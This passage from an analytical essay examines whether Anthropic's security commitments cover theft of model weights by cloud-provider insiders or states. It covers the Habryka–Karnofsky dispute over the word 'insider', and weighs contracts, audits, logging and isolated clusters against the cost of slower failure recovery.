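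In November 2025, Habryka argued that the promise covered espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because all three companies host Claude. On his reading, Anthropic had broken its policy unless it could stop a theft that a provider's own executives had ordered.

The participants in the exchange disagreed about the attackers, mostly over the word "insider", but nobody disputed that the protections apply to rented machines. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company made no exceptions for cloud deployments.

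Habryka reads "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. The policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees". He argued that if receiving the weights made a person an insider, Anthropic could send the weights unencrypted to a rival's chief executive without breaching its policy. He thought most readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, whereas Anthropic's interpretation would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

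Anthropic's reading of the policy came mainly from Holden Karnofsky, who works there. He said the May 2025 update had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems whoever employs them, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. He also doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners have authorised access to the weights. For models at this level, he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups.

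The two readings differed on what kind of access counts. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. Habryka answered that this strengthened his own case, because an executive who can get into the data centre but has no permission to read the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not apply. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find the weights difficult to extract, though he wasn't confident. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

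Anthropic's explanation of the exclusion favours Habryka's reading. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the May 2025 change partly on the ground that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of theft. That phrase fits a company's own staff better than the staff of three cloud providers.

Whether a provider's executive could get the weights is disputed. One commenter cited the Nitro System's limits on operator access, which NCC Group has reviewed. Habryka replied that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still read the memory. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such an attack.

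Another comment in the thread pointed out that criminal groups often break in by taking over an insider's account. A standard that doesn't cover threats from people with access to the weights may therefore do little against criminals who steal those people's logins, even though criminals are among the attackers it is meant to stop. The same problem arises if criminals steal the login of a provider's operator.

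### What Anthropic commits to now

Anthropic replaced the disputed policy in February 2026. The first version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could replace rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate top-level research. It says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

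The recommendation for automated research includes a rule that could settle whether developers need to protect their weights from their own compute providers. Developers would defend against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry safety regime, and companies inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined such a regime, Anthropic could rely on its rules and would have less need for technical measures to keep their executives from accessing the weights. It would still need to protect the weights from a state that had broken into one of those companies.

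The February *Risk Report* still contains both provisions behind the original dispute. It lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop, but excludes insiders who have access to systems that process weights. It still defines a sophisticated insider by access, without specifying who employs them.

The same report describes ten security controls. About half of them govern Anthropic's own staff and devices, such as hardware login keys and a second employee's approval for access to weights. These would not restrain a provider operator or an intruder in EKS. Two of the others are more relevant to a managed cluster:

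- Limits on outbound bandwidth make it slower to copy several terabytes and easier to notice.
- Network rules reject requests for sensitive resources from outside approved locations, even if the credentials are valid.

Anthropic also uses the cloud provider's policy tools to stop people from writing weights to unapproved storage, so it has to trust the provider's software to apply the rule.

Google and Microsoft run their own clouds, so the question takes a different form for them. Google employees operate the clusters that train its Gemini models, which makes them insiders by any definition. OpenAI is closer to Anthropic's position when it trains on CoreWeave's machines, though CoreWeave's assurance about staff access is weaker than the one AWS gives for EKS.

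### Can contracts, audits and logs stop a state?

**Contracts** mainly restrain companies that have a lot to lose. In an argument on Twitter that Habryka reproduces, Max Hodak, an entrepreneur, said that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught stealing a customer's weights than it could gain from them. Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30% of a company's value depends on having the best model, theft makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is:

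0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value

In that case, the theft would pay unless getting caught cost the company more than 30% of its value. If the chance of detection were 50%, a loss of more than 6% would deter it. Hodak replied to Habryka that the theft would also be a felony and would send executives to prison. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where a company took such a risk. The calculation leaves out prison sentences and the ordinary honesty of most executives, so it probably makes theft look more attractive than it is. Still, it shows that a contract deters theft much better when the customer can detect a breach. A foreign intelligence service has no contract with the developer and may not care if the provider suffers for the theft.

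Audits can check that a provider has sensible procedures and follows them, which is useful against a careless employee or a lone thief. But RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand an attacker with 100 people and a year to find a weakness, and some audits, such as NCC Group's six-week review of EKS, do not involve attacking the system.

Logs may reveal a theft, but the developer can't get the weights back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary business networks may not handle the volume of data that AI systems move. It also notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for four hours to investigate an alarm costs $800,000. After a few false alarms, the developer might hesitate to stop the run for a real one.

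Developers' own monitoring also has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post reviewing Anthropic's later report from a security perspective, notes that offline monitoring still missed some employees and some usage on sensitive clusters.

Together, these measures might be enough at SL3, where the attackers are criminals, corporate spies and disgruntled employees. They also make theft ordered by an executive less likely. At SL4 and above, a developer probably needs technical limits on what the managed layer can read, because the attacker may already control part of that layer.

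AWS's restrictions on EKS limit what its employees can do, not what its software can do, and a state that takes over the API server doesn't need an employee's help. A better test for SL4 is whether the weights stay secret after an attacker has taken full control of the scheduler and the API server. Ordinary managed Kubernetes and Slurm services would fail this test. Google's sealed machines might pass if they work as described, although the customer would still have to trust Google.

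### The price of keeping the provider out

Developers have good reasons to use managed services. One is fast recovery from hardware failures, which Reflection's Beam run needed 103 times in 21.9 days. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes. Suppose that, on an isolated cluster, an engineer had to approve and carry out each recovery by hand, and that this took an hour:

103 × (60 − 9.7) minutes ≈ 5,200 minutes, or about 86 hours

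The run would take around 16% longer, and its 6,144 GPUs would waste about 530,000 GPU-hours. A rival with automatic recovery would finish more than three days earlier. Manual recovery would be impossible on a cluster many times larger, with failures every few minutes.

Managed services also come with specialist security teams. Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw worldwide within three days of learning about it, whereas customers who run CycleCloud have to install each fix themselves. A small developer might take over its control plane to keep out state attackers and reach SL4. If it then patched too slowly, ordinary criminals could get in, and it would lose SL3 protection.

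Even Anthropic has found isolation difficult. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company was sceptical in May 2026, after initial discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on corresponding physical security. It plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. Starting with inference is sensible because researchers need much less access to a finished model than to one in training.

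Anthropic also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, according to its *Previous goals*. The two ambitious security projects it selected in April were the isolated prototype and a way to verify that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The second addresses sabotage because it could show that an intruder had swapped or altered a model after training.

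In October, Anthropic added security goals for its own data centres and for bare-metal deployments, in which software runs directly on physical machines. In its own buildings, Anthropic will have fewer outside companies to exclude, but it will have to provide more of the guards, firmware checks and repair staff itself.

A managed service could keep much of its speed on attested hardware, because the provider's software can replace a failed node without reading the checkpoint. The greater burden probably falls on the developer's own researchers, who could no longer log in to a training node and fix a failing run the same afternoon.
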